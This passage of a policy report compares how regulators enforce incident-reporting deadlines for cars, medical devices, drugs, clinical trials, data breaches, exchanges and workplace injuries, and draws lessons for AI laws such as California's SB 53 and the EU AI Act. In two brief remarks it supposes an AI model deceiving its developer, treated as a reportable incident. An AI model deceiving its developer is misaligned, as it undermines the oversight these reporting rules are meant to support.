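The other two companies did more than miss deadlines. Endovascular, a Guidant subsidiary, sold a device for repairing weakened arteries and had a sales representative in the operating room at every procedure. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California (2003) announced that the company had filed 172 reports and left out 2,628 others, including reports of 12 deaths. When an FDA inspector asked for all complaints about one type of malfunction, the company listed 55, although it knew of hundreds. More than half of what the company paid, $49 million, settled the claims about public health programmes.

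Guidant knew for ten months that some of its implanted defibrillators could short-circuit but went public only after three deaths, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Medical Device Manufacturer Guidant Sentenced for Failure to Report Defibrillator Safety Problems*. It had told the FDA that changes to the device were not meant to correct dangerous flaws. The company pleaded guilty to only two misdemeanours, one for this misleading report and one for failing to give notice, according to MPR News' *Judge weighs concerns with Guidant plea* (2010).

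All three prosecutions followed deaths or serious infections, which fits the pattern in cars and consumer products. Seven Endovascular employees exposed the company by writing anonymously to the FDA in October 2000. An inquiry from Senator Edward Kennedy's office also helped start the investigation, according to FDA's *Office of Criminal Investigation 2003*. The company did not tell the FDA about the missing reports until five months after the employees' letter.

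SB 53 has no equivalent of the misbranding rule, so its maximum penalty stays the same however much a developer earns from a model after hiding an incident.

### Clinical trials: visible lateness and no fines

A 2007 law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry, within a year of the trial's end. If a sponsor does not correct a violation within 30 days of an FDA notice, the agency can fine it for each day after that. Congress set the fine at $10,000 a day, and inflation adjustments have raised it to $15,107. A sponsor that ignored a notice for a year could owe about $5.1 million, five times the most that any of the three state AI laws allows for a first violation.

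Many clinical trial sponsors miss the deadline for reporting results. In *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) examined all 4,209 trials due to report by September 2019. Sponsors had posted results on time for 40.9% of the trials and, including late reports, for 63.8%, which left 1,523 with no results. Companies did better than universities and other non-industry sponsors. The figures had not improved since July 2018, and the researchers suggested that lack of enforcement was the likely reason.

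The FDA's own estimate is somewhat better. In April 2026 the FDA said that 29.6% of the studies very likely to fall under the law had no results on the registry. It had just sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers.

Formal action has been much rarer. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* counted 232 preliminary warnings since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021. In July 2026, the agency's public list, FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov*, listed no penalties for any of the eight. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports that the FDA sent two more noncompliance letters in October, to the drug companies Duchesnay and Addex Pharma. There is no sign that the agency has ever imposed the fine.

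Missed reporting deadlines are easy to detect. Anyone can compare a trial's completion date with the registry, and the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science's *Who’s sharing their clinical trial results?* lists overdue trials and how many days late each one is. A campaign group, Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, petitioned the FDA to impose fines and publish its preliminary warnings. The agency agreed to publish the warnings but refused to commit to fines, citing its discretion, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

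One reason for leniency is that sponsors may not know about the duty or may forget the date, as two Hogan Lovells lawyers said in *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results* (Al-Faruque, 2026). Another is that it can be hard to tell which trials the law covers. *Compliance with results reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* (2015) selected trials that seemed highly likely to fall under the law, but a sample review suggested that 45% of the industry-funded ones did not have to report. A public list of overdue trials therefore shows the FDA possible violations, and its staff must still establish that each trial is covered.

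That study also found that sponsors had posted only 13.4% of results within a year. The later figure of 40.9% covers a different set of trials under clearer rules, so the two are not directly comparable. Still, reporting seems to have improved a good deal without a single fine, which suggests that a deadline can help even when nobody enforces it. Hundreds of trials remain unreported years after their deadlines.

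When a regulator has no power to fine, the result is much the same as when it has the power and doesn't use it. Congress bars the FDA from fining companies that miss deadlines for required studies of drugs in children. *Delays in Pediatric Studies Required Under the US Pediatric Research Equity Act* (2025) found that the agency sent letters about a few of the delayed studies, and that most of those were still delayed years later.

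### Personal data: lateness as the smaller charge

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation to notify its national data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a personal-data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Late notice carries a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Authorities can also treat poor security as a violation of the regulation's basic principles, which doubles both limits.

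Two early decisions imposed penalties almost entirely for late reporting. In December 2020, Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Twitter €450,000 over a bug that had made some users' private posts public. Twitter's American parent company had identified a possible breach by 3 January 2019, but the legally responsible Irish subsidiary learned of it on 7 January and notified the commission the next day. The subsidiary argued that it had met the deadline. The commission decided that it should have known by 3 January, reasoning that a company cannot excuse its ignorance by blaming a contractor for not passing on the news. It also found that Twitter had documented the breach poorly. Other European authorities had objected that the fine the commission first proposed was too low.

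Booking.com reported a data breach 22 days late. Criminals had tricked hotel staff in the United Arab Emirates into giving up their passwords and obtained the details of more than 4,000 guests, including some credit card numbers. The company learned of this on 13 January 2019 and told the Dutch authority on 7 February. The authority fined it €475,000, only slightly more than Twitter paid for reporting about two days late.

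Fines for poor security have been far larger. In October 2020 Britain's data protection regulator fined British Airways £20 million for weak security, although the airline had reported the attack promptly. The same regulator fined Capita, an outsourcing company, £14 million in October 2025 for failures that let attackers take the data of 6.6 million people. In January 2026 France's data protection regulator fined two telecoms companies, Free Mobile and Free, a total of €42 million, mainly for weak security but also because their notice to customers left out required information.

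In December 2024 the Irish Data Protection Commission fined Meta €251 million over a 2018 breach of Facebook accounts. The case offers the clearest comparison because the commission set a separate fine for each charge. It imposed €240 million for failing to build data protection into the product and €11 million for an incomplete notification and inadequate records. The reporting charges made up 4.4% of the total. One case cannot give a general ratio, but it shows that reporting may account for little of a fine even when the regulator proves a reporting violation.

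Under American health-privacy law, a hospital or insurer has 60 days from discovering a breach to notify patients. If the breach affects at least 500 people, the organization must also notify the Department of Health and Human Services within the same period. Presence Health, a hospital network in Illinois, lost paper operating-room schedules with details of 836 patients and told the department 101 days after discovering the loss. In January 2017 it agreed to pay $475,000 in the department's first settlement for late notice alone, which did not require proof that a stranger had read the schedules.

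Few settlements since then have depended so heavily on late or missing notice. Sentara Hospitals paid $2.175 million in 2019 after it sent 577 patients' information to wrong addresses and reported only eight of those patients as affected, though the settlement also covered a missing contract with its parent company. Several settlements in 2025 involved both late notice and a failure to assess security risks, including $3 million from Solara Medical Supplies and $600,000 from PIH Health, both after phishing attacks. The department could probably have obtained a settlement in these cases without the deadline.

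### Securities: a $10 million penalty for a harmless intrusion

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, requires exchanges to contact it immediately about an intrusion into important systems and to send a written update within 24 hours. An exchange is exempt if it immediately concludes, or reasonably estimates, that the intrusion had no more than a minimal effect.

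In April 2021 another company warned Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), the owner of the New York Stock Exchange, about a possible weakness in its remote-access system. ICE found malicious code on one of its devices. It took four days to conclude that the effect was minimal, and for several of those days its security staff did not tell the legal and compliance officials at its subsidiaries. The SEC learned of the intrusion when it contacted ICE while looking into similar weaknesses elsewhere. In May 2024 ICE agreed to pay $10 million.

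This case is the best evidence so far that a late report can bring a large penalty even when there is no harm. The SEC did not charge the company with poor security, and the intrusion was minor. The outcome depends on a regulator that values prompt reporting for its own sake, and the SEC was divided on that. Two of its five commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, objected that the penalty was disproportionate.

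The SEC also brings cases over late filings in batches. In September 2024 it fined 23 companies and individuals a total of more than $3.8 million for late reports on share ownership and insiders' trades. Its staff had searched the filings for those who were repeatedly late. Trades and filings are both dated, so a computer can find most of the violations. The penalties were also low enough for people to settle.

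The SEC sued the software company SolarWinds in 2023 over its statements about its security before and after a major hack. A judge dismissed most of the case in 2024, and the SEC dropped the rest in November 2025. This is only one case, but it supports the idea that a missed deadline is easier to punish than a misleading account of a risk.

### When deadlines dominate

| Duty | Can the authority punish the underlying conduct? | Can outsiders see lateness? | Means of punishment | Role of lateness |
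|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle and product defects | Rarely | Usually only after a recall | Settlement or lawsuit | Main charge |
| Device reports | Yes | Rarely | Low civil cap; prosecution for large sums | Basis of a few very large cases |
| Trial results | Usually nothing to punish | Yes | Daily fine, after a notice and 30 days | Almost unused |
| Personal data (EU) | Yes, with higher maximum fines | Rarely | Authority imposes fines itself | Minor charge |
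| Health data (US) | Yes | Rarely | Settlement or civil penalty | Usually a secondary charge |
| Intrusions at exchanges | Only if security rules were broken | Rarely | Settlement or SEC proceeding | Sole charge in the main case |
| Share-ownership reports | Usually nothing to punish | Yes | Small settlements in bulk | Sole or main charge |

The share of cases and money that lateness accounts for seems to depend mostly on whether the authority can punish the underlying conduct. Data protection authorities can fine a company for weak security, and those fines are far larger than the ones for late notice. NHTSA, which usually has no such alternative, penalises the delay. Medical devices fit this pattern less well, because the government had other charges against Endovascular and Guidant. But a missing report is unusually useful to prosecutors in device cases, because the misbranding rule lets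 them base the fine on sales.

Being able to see that a report is late helps enforcement much less than one might expect. Trial results and share-ownership reports are both public and dated, yet the SEC brings batches of cases over late ownership reports, while the FDA brings none over late trial results. SEC cases seem to be easier and more attractive to bring. The SEC can offer a small settlement for a violation that is plain from the filing. The FDA has to decide whether the law covers the trial, send two letters, wait and then seek a fine, often from a university or an individual doctor. The FDA can also choose whether to do any of this, and has repeatedly preferred reminders, so an agency needs the will to enforce as well as staff and a simple penalty power.

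Seven duties are too few to test these conditions properly, and the well-known cases are the ones that ended in a payment. Even so, the conditions suggest different outcomes for AI laws in the United States and Europe. SB 53 resembles the defect laws because it punishes procedural violations, not the harm itself. But late-reporting cases will probably be few, because outsiders will rarely be able to tell that a report is late and the Attorney General must go to court to collect a fairly small penalty.

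The EU's AI Act looks more like data protection law. Article 55 also requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks and keep the models secure, and breaching any of these duties carries the same maximum fine as a late report. If a stolen model causes serious damage, the AI Office can charge the provider with poor security and add the late report as a second violation. The office would have most reason to rely on the deadline alone when a provider had good security but reported late, as with the intrusion at Intercontinental Exchange.

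## How firms behaved after being penalised

In May 2014, General Motors (GM) agreed to pay $35 million for reporting an ignition switch defect late. Transportation Secretary Anthony Foxx said the announcement "puts all manufacturers on notice" (quoted in Wyoming Public Media, 2014). If such warnings work, companies should report sooner after they or a competitor are penalised. The evidence that they do is thin, consisting of a few repeat cases, the terms of consent orders, and statistics that researchers mostly gathered for other purposes.

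### Repeat offenders

BMW is the clearest case of a repeat offender. In February 2012 it agreed to pay $3 million after NHTSA examined 16 of its 2010 recalls and found that it had reported some of them late. It also promised to change how it decided on recalls, according to Automotive Fleet's *BMW to Pay $3M for Delayed Reporting of 2010 Recalls* (2012). Less than four years later it accepted a second penalty, of up to $40 million. Automotive Fleet's *BMW Faces $20M Penalty for Safety Violations* (2015) reports that $10 million was due in cash, $10 million had to be spent on compliance and $20 million was deferred.

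The second case began when a Mini Cooper failed a side-impact test in October 2014. BMW replied that the car's label gave the wrong weight. It agreed to correct the label and to add side protection through a service campaign, a voluntary repair short of a recall. In July 2015 a Mini with the extra protection also failed, and NHTSA learned that BMW had never launched the campaign. BMW admitted recalling the cars late. It also admitted that since 2012 it had repeatedly been late in notifying owners and dealers and in filing quarterly progress reports.

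Toyota agreed in 2010 to pay $48.8 million over three investigations, one of them about floor mats that could trap the accelerator pedal. In December 2012 it agreed to pay another $17.35 million, then the legal maximum, over the same hazard in two Lexus models. Automotive Fleet's *Toyota and NHTSA Reach Settlement, Automaker to Pay $17.35 Million* (2012) says NHTSA's staff spotted a trend in owners' complaints and early-warning data, and contacted Toyota in May 2012. A month later Toyota disclosed 63 alleged incidents dating back to 2009. It settled without admitting a violation.

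Two other companies also paid twice, but their second penalties say little about deterrence.

| Company | Earlier penalty | Later penalty | Did the later violation follow the earlier penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | $3 million, February 2012 | Up to $40 million, December 2015 | Yes |
| Toyota | $48.8 million, 2010 | $17.35 million, December 2012 | Partly; the incidents began in 2009 |
| Fiat Chrysler | $105 million, July 2015 | $70 million, December 2015 | Mostly not; the under-reporting began in 2003 |
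| Daimler | $20 million (Mercedes-Benz cars), late 2019 | $30 million (trucks), December 2020 | No; the inquiry into the trucks opened in 2018 |

A larger first penalty might not have deterred BMW. Toyota had paid 16 times as much as BMW and was in trouble again within two years.

A company can also improve a lot after a penalty and still offend again. BMW issued 162 recalls between 2009 and 2018, or about 16 a year. Suppose it used to report 10% of its recalls late and the first penalty cut that to 5%. Over the next three years it would issue about 48 recalls, with a 91% chance of reporting at least one late. NHTSA probably also watches a company more closely after catching it once, which makes a second case more likely even if the company behaves better.

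The BMW case shows that a small penalty and a promise of internal changes can fail to fix even routine tasks, such as sending letters to owners on time. It is not evidence of how often this happens, because companies that improved after one penalty would attract no further attention.

### What the consent orders required

In later settlements, NHTSA relied less on promises. GM had to submit reports and meet with the agency, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation. Foley & Lardner's *NHTSA and GM Agree to Resolve Timeliness Claims* reports that GM also owed an extra $7,000 a day until it handed over the report of its internal investigation. Fiat Chrysler had an independent monitor for three years and had to teach other carmakers good safety practice at conferences, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2015).

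The orders for Daimler Trucks, Volvo Group and Ford had similar parts but became more demanding.

| Duty | Daimler Trucks, 2020 | Volvo Group, 2023 | Ford, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data systems | Software to detect defect trends; better collection of safety information from business units | $20 million for software to detect defect trends | Defect-detection software, a test laboratory and a system for tracing parts to individual cars |
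| Review of past recalls | None in NHTSA's announcement | All recalls since July 2013 | All recalls of the previous three years |
| Independent oversight | None in NHTSA's announcement | Auditor approved by NHTSA | Third party chosen by NHTSA |
| Meetings with NHTSA | Regular | Quarterly | Quarterly, plus a monthly list of safety issues |
| Length | Two years, plus an optional third | Three years, plus up to two more | Three years, plus an optional fourth |

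The Daimler terms come from NHTSA. The Ford terms come from several accounts, including Insurance Journal's *Ford Hit With Near-Record $165 Million Penalty on Recall Failure* (2024) for the meetings and Consumer Reports for the laboratory and parts tracing. If Ford finds that an old recall covered too few cars, it must file a new one within five business days, according to Automotive Dive.

Volvo Group's order, published by NHTSA, shows how the process works:

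1. Within 30 days, Volvo Group hires the auditor at its own expense. The auditor may interview staff and ask to attend meetings, and must tell NHTSA if the company refuses access.
2. Within 180 days, the company presents NHTSA with a plan, timetable and cost estimate for the data system. It must pay the Treasury any part of the $20 million that it does not spend.
3. Within nine months, a consultant working under the auditor re-examines the old recalls and looks for dealer bulletins and early-warning data that the company never sent. Volvo Group then certifies which corrections it has made and which recommendations it has rejected.
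4. Every three months, the auditor reports to NHTSA. The company sees a draft at least a week earlier and may suggest corrections, which the auditor is free to reject.

Volvo Group owes no penalty for past violations that it corrects before the nine-month certification, an amnesty that SB 53 lacks. The amnesty is close to what Kaplow and Shavell's model recommends, because the company gains by confessing old violations and the auditor makes NHTSA more likely to find them anyway.

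The deferred penalty puts pressure on the company for as long as the order lasts. If NHTSA believes that Volvo Group has materially broken the law or the order, it sends a notice and the company has 30 days to respond. If the two sides cannot agree, NHTSA decides whether to collect some or all of the $45 million. Hyundai's 2020 order weakens this pressure over time. According to NHTSA, $11 million of its $46 million deferred penalty lapses after each of the first two years without a violation, which leaves $24 million that NHTSA could still collect in the third.

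There is little public evidence that these programmes worked. Volvo Group's auditor sends its quarterly reports to NHTSA and the company. NHTSA closed its investigation on the basis of the order, according to its closing notice, so the closure is not evidence that reporting had improved. Volvo Group also said that "wide-ranging improvements" were already under way when it settled, as Overdrive's *NHTSA announces $130 million consent order to Volvo Group North America* reports. If that is true, any later progress cannot be due to the order alone.

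Fiat Chrysler's case offers some support for supervision, since the company disclosed its under-reporting two months after the settlement that gave it a monitor. But the disclosure followed from a data discrepancy, which might have led the company to the problem even without a monitor.

Ford's recalls have increased since its order. It had already led the industry in recalls for three years and had issued 58 by November 2024, according to Pickup Truck Talk's *NHTSA fines Ford $165M for failure to meet federal recall requirements* (2024). By the middle of 2025, it had issued more recalls that year than any carmaker ever had in a full year. The order may have caused part of the increase by making Ford re-examine old recalls and decide faster. Poor quality could also explain the increase, and the number of recalls does not measure how promptly Ford reported each defect.

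### The recall wave of 2014 and 2015

Companies recalled about 64 million vehicles in the United States in 2014, nearly three times as many as in 2013, and the annual total stayed high for several years. The GM and Takata penalties came too late to explain much of the initial rise. GM announced its first ignition-switch recall on 7 February 2014, three months before it settled, and Takata's consent order followed in November 2015.

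A few very large defects also account for much of the total number of vehicles recalled. GM's ignition-switch recall covered almost 2.2 million vehicles in the United States after two expansions, and Takata's air bags led to recalls by many carmakers at once. Defects this large could raise the total sharply even if companies handled ordinary defects exactly as before.

Carmakers risked criminal prosecution and private lawsuits as well as civil penalties. According to Steinzor's *(Still) "Unsafe at Any Speed"* (2015), by early summer 2015 the administrator of GM's compensation fund had linked 104 deaths to the switches, and the press was reporting that federal investigators had found criminal wrongdoing. That September GM agreed to pay $900 million to resolve the criminal case, about 26 times its civil penalty. The Center for Justice & Democracy's *Litigation's Safety Role; Auto Recalls and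 Beyond* summarises a 2016 law review article which found that lawsuits played a substantive part in several big recalls, including those over GM's switches and Takata's air bags. The centre campaigns for access to the courts, so it has reason to emphasise this finding.

### Did companies recall cars sooner?

How long companies waited before each recall is a better test than the number of recalls. Astvansh, Ball and Josefy (2022), in *The Recall Decision Exposed*, collected the chronologies that carmakers must include in their recall reports. Across 2,120 recalls by 27 manufacturers, an average of 282 days passed between the first event in the chronology, which they took as the date the company became aware of the defect, and the recall.

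| Year of recall | All recalls | Recalls the company began itself | Recalls NHTSA influenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 268 days | 249 days | 369 days |
| 2010 | 266 | 247 | 373 |
| 2011 | 341 | 269 | 776 |
| 2012 | 269 | 233 | 463 |
| 2013 | 312 | 301 | 385 |
| 2014 | 269 | 248 | 558 |
| 2015 | 292 | 264 | 518 |
| 2016 | 238 | 240 | 223 |
| 2017 | 312 | 308 | 344 |
| 2018 | 271 | 243 | 451 |

The simple average of the yearly figures for all recalls fell from 291 days in 2009–2013 to 276 in 2014–2018, a small change compared with the swings from year to year. For recalls that companies began themselves, the averages were 260 and 261 days. If the big penalties made carmakers decide faster, the effect was too small to see in these averages.

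This is the best before-and-after evidence available for the industry, but it cannot rule out deterrence. A carmaker afraid of penalties might search its files and recall cars for defects it had known about for years. Those recalls would raise the average delay even though the company had become more careful. Large recalls also take longer, averaging 571 days when they cover more than 500,000 vehicles and 125 days when they cover fewer than 100, so a shift towards larger recalls could hide faster decisions.

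The companies themselves report when they learned of a defect, and they have an obvious reason to choose a late date. Astvansh and colleagues looked for complaints to NHTSA about the same defect made before the date the company gave. They found such complaints for only 21 recalls, but a company's own engineers could have known about a defect before any customer complained to the government.

In these data, a firm's average speed also does not predict whether it is penalised. Ford averaged 172 days and GM 160, among the shortest in the industry, while Toyota averaged 429 and BMW 363. Yet Ford and GM both received some of NHTSA's best-known penalties during or after the period. One unusually bad case can evidently matter more to the agency than a company's usual record.

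Other studies find that financial considerations affect when carmakers announce recalls. *The Social Cost of Strategic Disclosure Timing* (Xie, 2018) used a difference-in-differences design to compare changes over time at carmakers with different amounts of long-term debt falling due. Companies that needed to refinance delayed large safety recalls, and the effect was economically large. *Hiding in the Herd* (Mukherjee, Ball and colleagues, 2021) found that carmakers announce recalls in clusters. According to the Kelley School of Business, 73% of recalls in the data fell into 266 clusters, which lasted 34 days on average. The first company in a cluster suffered the largest stock market penalty, so carmakers had a reason to wait for another to go first.

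Ball said carmakers might be delaying consciously or unconsciously. Shared parts could also explain the clusters, since carmakers mentioned a supplier in 47% of the recalls Astvansh and colleagues studied.

A regulator that wants to punish such delays needs to know when the company learned of the defect. The FDA has required companies recalling drugs and medical devices to give the specific date they became aware of the problem, while NHTSA has not, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Automakers delay recalls to minimize stock penalties*. NHTSA receives the chronologies, but one of its senior officials told Astvansh and colleagues that the agency did not have them in a form it could analyse. California may have the same difficulty, because the deadline under SB 53 runs from the date of discovery, but a report need not give that date.

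### Small sums beside the cost of a recall

GM took in about $34 billion in the quarter before its 2014 settlement, WNIJ (2014) reported. Its $35 million penalty equalled a little over two hours of revenue at that rate. Ford owed $65 million in cash in 2024, when its chief executive was pressing managers to cut billions from its warranty costs, according to Transport Topics' *Ford Hit With $165 Million Penalty on Recall Failure*.

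Recalls cost far more than the penalties. In *Essays on Product Recall Decision and Effect*, Singh (2021) cites an estimate that carmakers spent about $22.1 billion on recalls in 2016 alone. Companies paid $637 million in NHTSA's large settlements from 1999 to 2024, about 3% of that one-year figure. Singh also finds that wholesale prices of recalled used vehicles fell by about 10%, a loss that repairs do not cover.

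Even so, a modest penalty can discourage delay if the company expects to recall the cars eventually. Suppose a recall would cost $100 million. Postponing it for a year at 6% interest saves $6 million, so a $35 million penalty makes delay unprofitable on average once the chance of paying it exceeds 17%. A company that hopes never to recall the cars saves the full $100 million if nobody finds out and pays $135 million if somebody does, so it reports only if the chance of detection is at least 74%. These figures ignore lawsuits and profits from continued sales, but they suggest that small penalties deter delay better than they deter concealment.

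As a share of revenue, SB 53's $1 million maximum penalty is larger for the smallest companies it covers than GM's penalty was for GM. It equals about 17 hours of revenue for a developer with $500 million a year and 26 minutes for one with $20 billion.

### How companies adapt

Elliot Kaye, then chairman of the CPSC, said in 2015 that some companies might make tens of millions of dollars from a product and then "live with" a civil penalty of $1.5 million. He described companies that decided to "get through the season" before reporting. In their 2016 statement, Kaye and a fellow commissioner said there was "little doubt" that some companies had calculated that staying silent was profitable. They named no companies, so this remains an allegation. They were arguing for higher penalties, but they had also read the case files.

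Research on cars makes the allegation plausible. *Product Recall Delay and Product Cycle* finds that a large recall hurts a car model's future sales only if it comes early in the model's life. In the paper's theoretical model, a company that discovers a defect early may therefore delay the recall. *Before It's Too Late*, a theoretical paper, finds that companies tempted to delay also put less effort into investigating defects.

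Firms' narrow readings of what triggers a reporting deadline are better documented. Hyundai told NHTSA in its 2015 recall report that it had not considered engine failures a safety problem, because noises and warning lights usually led drivers to bring their cars in before the engine stalled. It changed its mind about three months after the agency raised the issue. For later models with similar engines, it first extended the warranty and issued a recall only in 2017. This account is Hyundai's own, but the company disputed NHTSA's claim that the recalls were late. If a model deceived its developer, the developer could similarly argue that the deception did not "materially" increase the risk.

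BMW's admission is the strongest evidence of a company delaying a repair it had promised. Xie's study supports the broader claim that companies postpone recall decisions for financial reasons, but that intention is inferred from statistics.

Anton Valukas, the lawyer who led GM's internal inquiry in 2014, reported that some employees took no notes at safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers did not want any. This does not establish that the lawyers told them not to. The Hyundai and Volvo Group consent orders protect documents covered by legal privilege, which keeps communications between lawyers and clients confidential. The companies need only use "best efforts" to give the auditor the information in another form. A company that conducts an inquiry through its lawyers may therefore be able to withhold written findings even from an auditor it has agreed to accept.

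Some companies may try to influence the regulator instead. Singh estimates that about $417,000 of extra lobbying spending is associated with one fewer voluntary recall, and that the regulator's decisions also tend to favour companies that lobby. The study tries to test whether lobbying causes these effects by using instrumental variables, which are outside factors that affect lobbying but should not affect recalls directly. The result depends on whether those factors meet that condition.

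Penalties could also make companies report too early or too often, but there is little evidence of this so far. In a second study, Singh models carmakers and NHTSA as players who each guess what the other will do about a possible defect. Carmakers were more likely to recall cars voluntarily when they expected NHTSA to demand it. The estimated coefficient of 6.722 means each additional percentage point in the expected chance of a demand raises the odds of a voluntary recall by about 7%. This is evidence that carmakers act early under pressure, but the pressure came from a possible recall demand rather than a penalty for lateness, and the result does not show that the recalls were unnecessary.

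In their 2016 statement, the commissioners said consumer product companies were filing roughly 500 to 600 reports a year. The average over the previous decade was 530. The maximum penalty rose eightfold during that decade, so if companies had responded by filing many more reports defensively, the latest figures should have been well above the average.

Carmakers have a strong reason not to report harmless defects, because a defect report generally commits them to repairing every affected car for free. Rupp and Taylor (2002), in *Who Initiates Recalls and Who Cares?*, found that between 1980 and 1998 carmakers were more likely to initiate a recall themselves when it was cheap, which suggests that repair costs affect which recalls they start voluntarily. An AI developer that reports an incident under SB 53 has no such repair obligation, so it lacks this reason not to report harmless incidents.

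## What regulators received: volume, delay and usefulness

The number of reports to the CPSC stayed level after penalties rose eightfold, but this doesn't show whether companies were withholding reports, because nobody knows how many dangerous products they had found. The 20% drop in reports after the 1981 confidentiality rule is also hard to interpret, because the commissioners who cited it in the CPSC statement took it from a 1983 law review article and were arguing for the rule's repeal.

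A better measure compares the reports with an independent record of the same events. For workplace injuries, hospital records can serve this purpose, because hospitals treat injured workers whether or not the employer reports the injury to the government.

### Workplace injuries: over half the reports never came

Since January 2015, American employers have had to report any work-related amputation, loss of an eye or overnight hospital admission to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the workplace safety regulator, within 24 hours. The trigger is unusually simple because nobody has to decide who was at fault. OSHA received 10,388 reports in the first year, fewer than the 12,000 it had projected, according to Business Insurance's *OSHA says injury report tally falls short in first year*. Michaels (2016), the agency's head, estimated in *Year One of OSHA's Severe Injury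 Reporting Program* that "perhaps 50% or more" of severe injuries went unreported, based partly on workers' compensation claims.

In Michigan, Reilly, Wang and Rosenman matched employers' reports of amputations with hospital records by name, employer, date and type of injury in *Evaluation of the characteristics of injured workers and employer compliance*. They had already used the same method for hospital admissions in *Evaluation of the characteristics of workers injured on the job requiring hospitalization*.

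| Michigan, 2016–2018 | Amputations | Hospital admissions |
|---|---|---|
| Cases found in either source | 1,366 | 2,887 |
| Cases employers reported | 575 (42%) | 1,260 (44%) |
| Cases only hospitals reported | 791 | 1,627 |
| Cases only employers reported | 213 | 649 |
| Share employers reported, by year | 39.6%, 44.9%, 41.9% | 42.0%, 43.6%, 45.0% |

Neither series improved significantly over the three years. The true shares are probably lower, because some injuries appear in neither source. Hospitals knew of 1,153 amputations, and employers had reported 362 of those, or 31%. If employers also reported 31% of the amputations that hospitals missed, about 465 more cases appear in neither source. Reilly and colleagues estimated this using capture–recapture, a statistical method that in its simplest form assumes the two sources are independent. A Massachusetts analysis based on workers' compensation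 claims found that employers reported 38 of 120 serious amputations, or 32%.

Michigan employers with at least 250 staff reported 68% of amputations, while those with ten or fewer reported 18%. Frontier developers are large companies with legal departments, so they would probably report a larger share of incidents than the overall rate. But even Michigan's large employers failed to report about a third of their amputations, and an amputation is much easier to recognise than a model deceiving its developer.

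Some employers also reported hospital cases that the rule did not cover, such as heart attacks, car crashes and visits without an overnight stay. Reilly and colleagues excluded 257 of these reports, which made up 17% of everything employers sent in this category. Over-reporting can therefore occur alongside failure to report, and the total number of reports could remain stable despite both.

OSHA issued 1,865 citations for late or missing reports between January 2015 and April 2017, according to *OSHA Needs to Improve the Guidance for Its Fatality and Severe Injury Reporting Program* (2018), an audit by the Department of Labor's inspector general. The initial penalties totalled about $5.2 million, or roughly $2,800 per citation. OSHA brought far more late-reporting cases in that period than NHTSA and the CPSC have in decades, yet employers still failed to report perhaps half of the injuries.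 Michaels thought that some employers knew about the duty but didn't report because the cost of not reporting seemed low, as Kaplow and Shavell's model predicts.

Enforcement was also inconsistent. The auditors examined 21 deaths and severe injuries that employers had reported between two and 47 days after the event, and concluded that OSHA should have penalised the employer in 17 of these cases but had not. In March 2016 the agency raised its standard penalty for not reporting a severe injury from $1,000 to $5,000. Yet in 2024 it received 7,327 reports of hospital admissions and 2,426 of amputations, 4% and 8% fewer than in 2015. It is unclear from these counts whether workplaces became safer or employers reported a smaller share of injuries.

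### Drugs and medical devices: how late is late?

Drug companies have 15 days to send the FDA any report they receive of a serious and unexpected reaction. *Drug Manufacturers' Delayed Disclosure of Serious and Unexpected Adverse Events* (Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic, 2015) measured how long companies took to submit 1.6 million reports between 2004 and June 2014. According to MDedge's *Drug manufacturers delayed reporting serious unexpected adverse events*, companies missed the deadline for 9.94% of these reports, including more than 40,000 that involved deaths.

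Drug companies were slower to submit reports involving a death than other reports, according to *Are Big Drug Companies Too Slow to Report Patient Deaths* (Andrews, 2015). They took between 16 and 90 days to submit 6.4% of reports involving a death and 5.2% of the others. They took more than 90 days to submit almost 6% of reports involving a death and 4% of the others. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as the patient's age and who had told the company.

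Companies may have spent longer checking reports of deaths. The rule allows no extra time for that, because the FDA wants the raw information and doesn't ask the company whether the drug was to blame. Checking also wouldn't easily explain delays of several months. The researchers suspected that the problem was worse than their figures showed, since companies report when they first heard of a reaction and decide whether to call it serious. The FDA had written to companies complaining that they had misused both the date and the "serious" classification.

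Despite these doubts, about 90% of the reports were on time, and fear of punishment probably wasn't the reason. The editor of the journal that published the study said that no company had faced disciplinary action for late reports, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Drug manufacturers delay reporting serious adverse events*. Filing on time is probably routine for drug companies, because they handle these reports in large numbers and need the FDA's approval for their products. An AI developer with one reportable incident in three years will not have that routine.

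The record for medical devices is worse, although their makers have twice as long to report. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) studied 4.43 million reports that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022. It compared the date the manufacturer said it had learned of the event with the date the FDA received the report. About 71% of reports were on time, 4.5% arrived after 31 to 180 days, and 9.1% arrived after more than 180 days. The remaining 15.5% had no valid date.

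BMJ Group's press release on the study, *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, says that over 1.2 million reports missed the deadline. That total includes the 685,094 undated reports, some of which may have been on time. The study shows that about 600,000 were late, or 16% of the reports with usable dates.

| What the report was about | All reports | Shown to be late | Share late |
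|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 13,587 | 1,004 | 7.4% |
| Injury | 1,552,268 | 198,051 | 12.8% |
| Malfunction | 2,866,693 | 401,442 | 14.0% |

Device makers were late less often with deaths than with other events, the opposite of what the drug study found. The difference may be smaller than it looks because device reports often misclassify deaths as injuries or malfunctions, according to MedTech Dive. Still, the two studies together give little support to the idea that companies generally delay reporting their most serious events.

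Two-thirds of the late device reports arrived after more than six months, so a slightly longer deadline would have made little difference to them. Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports. *Evaluation of reporting trends in the MAUDE Database* (2025) found that manufacturers took 89 days on average to report malfunctions, nearly three times the limit, but a minority of very late reports could raise the average that far.

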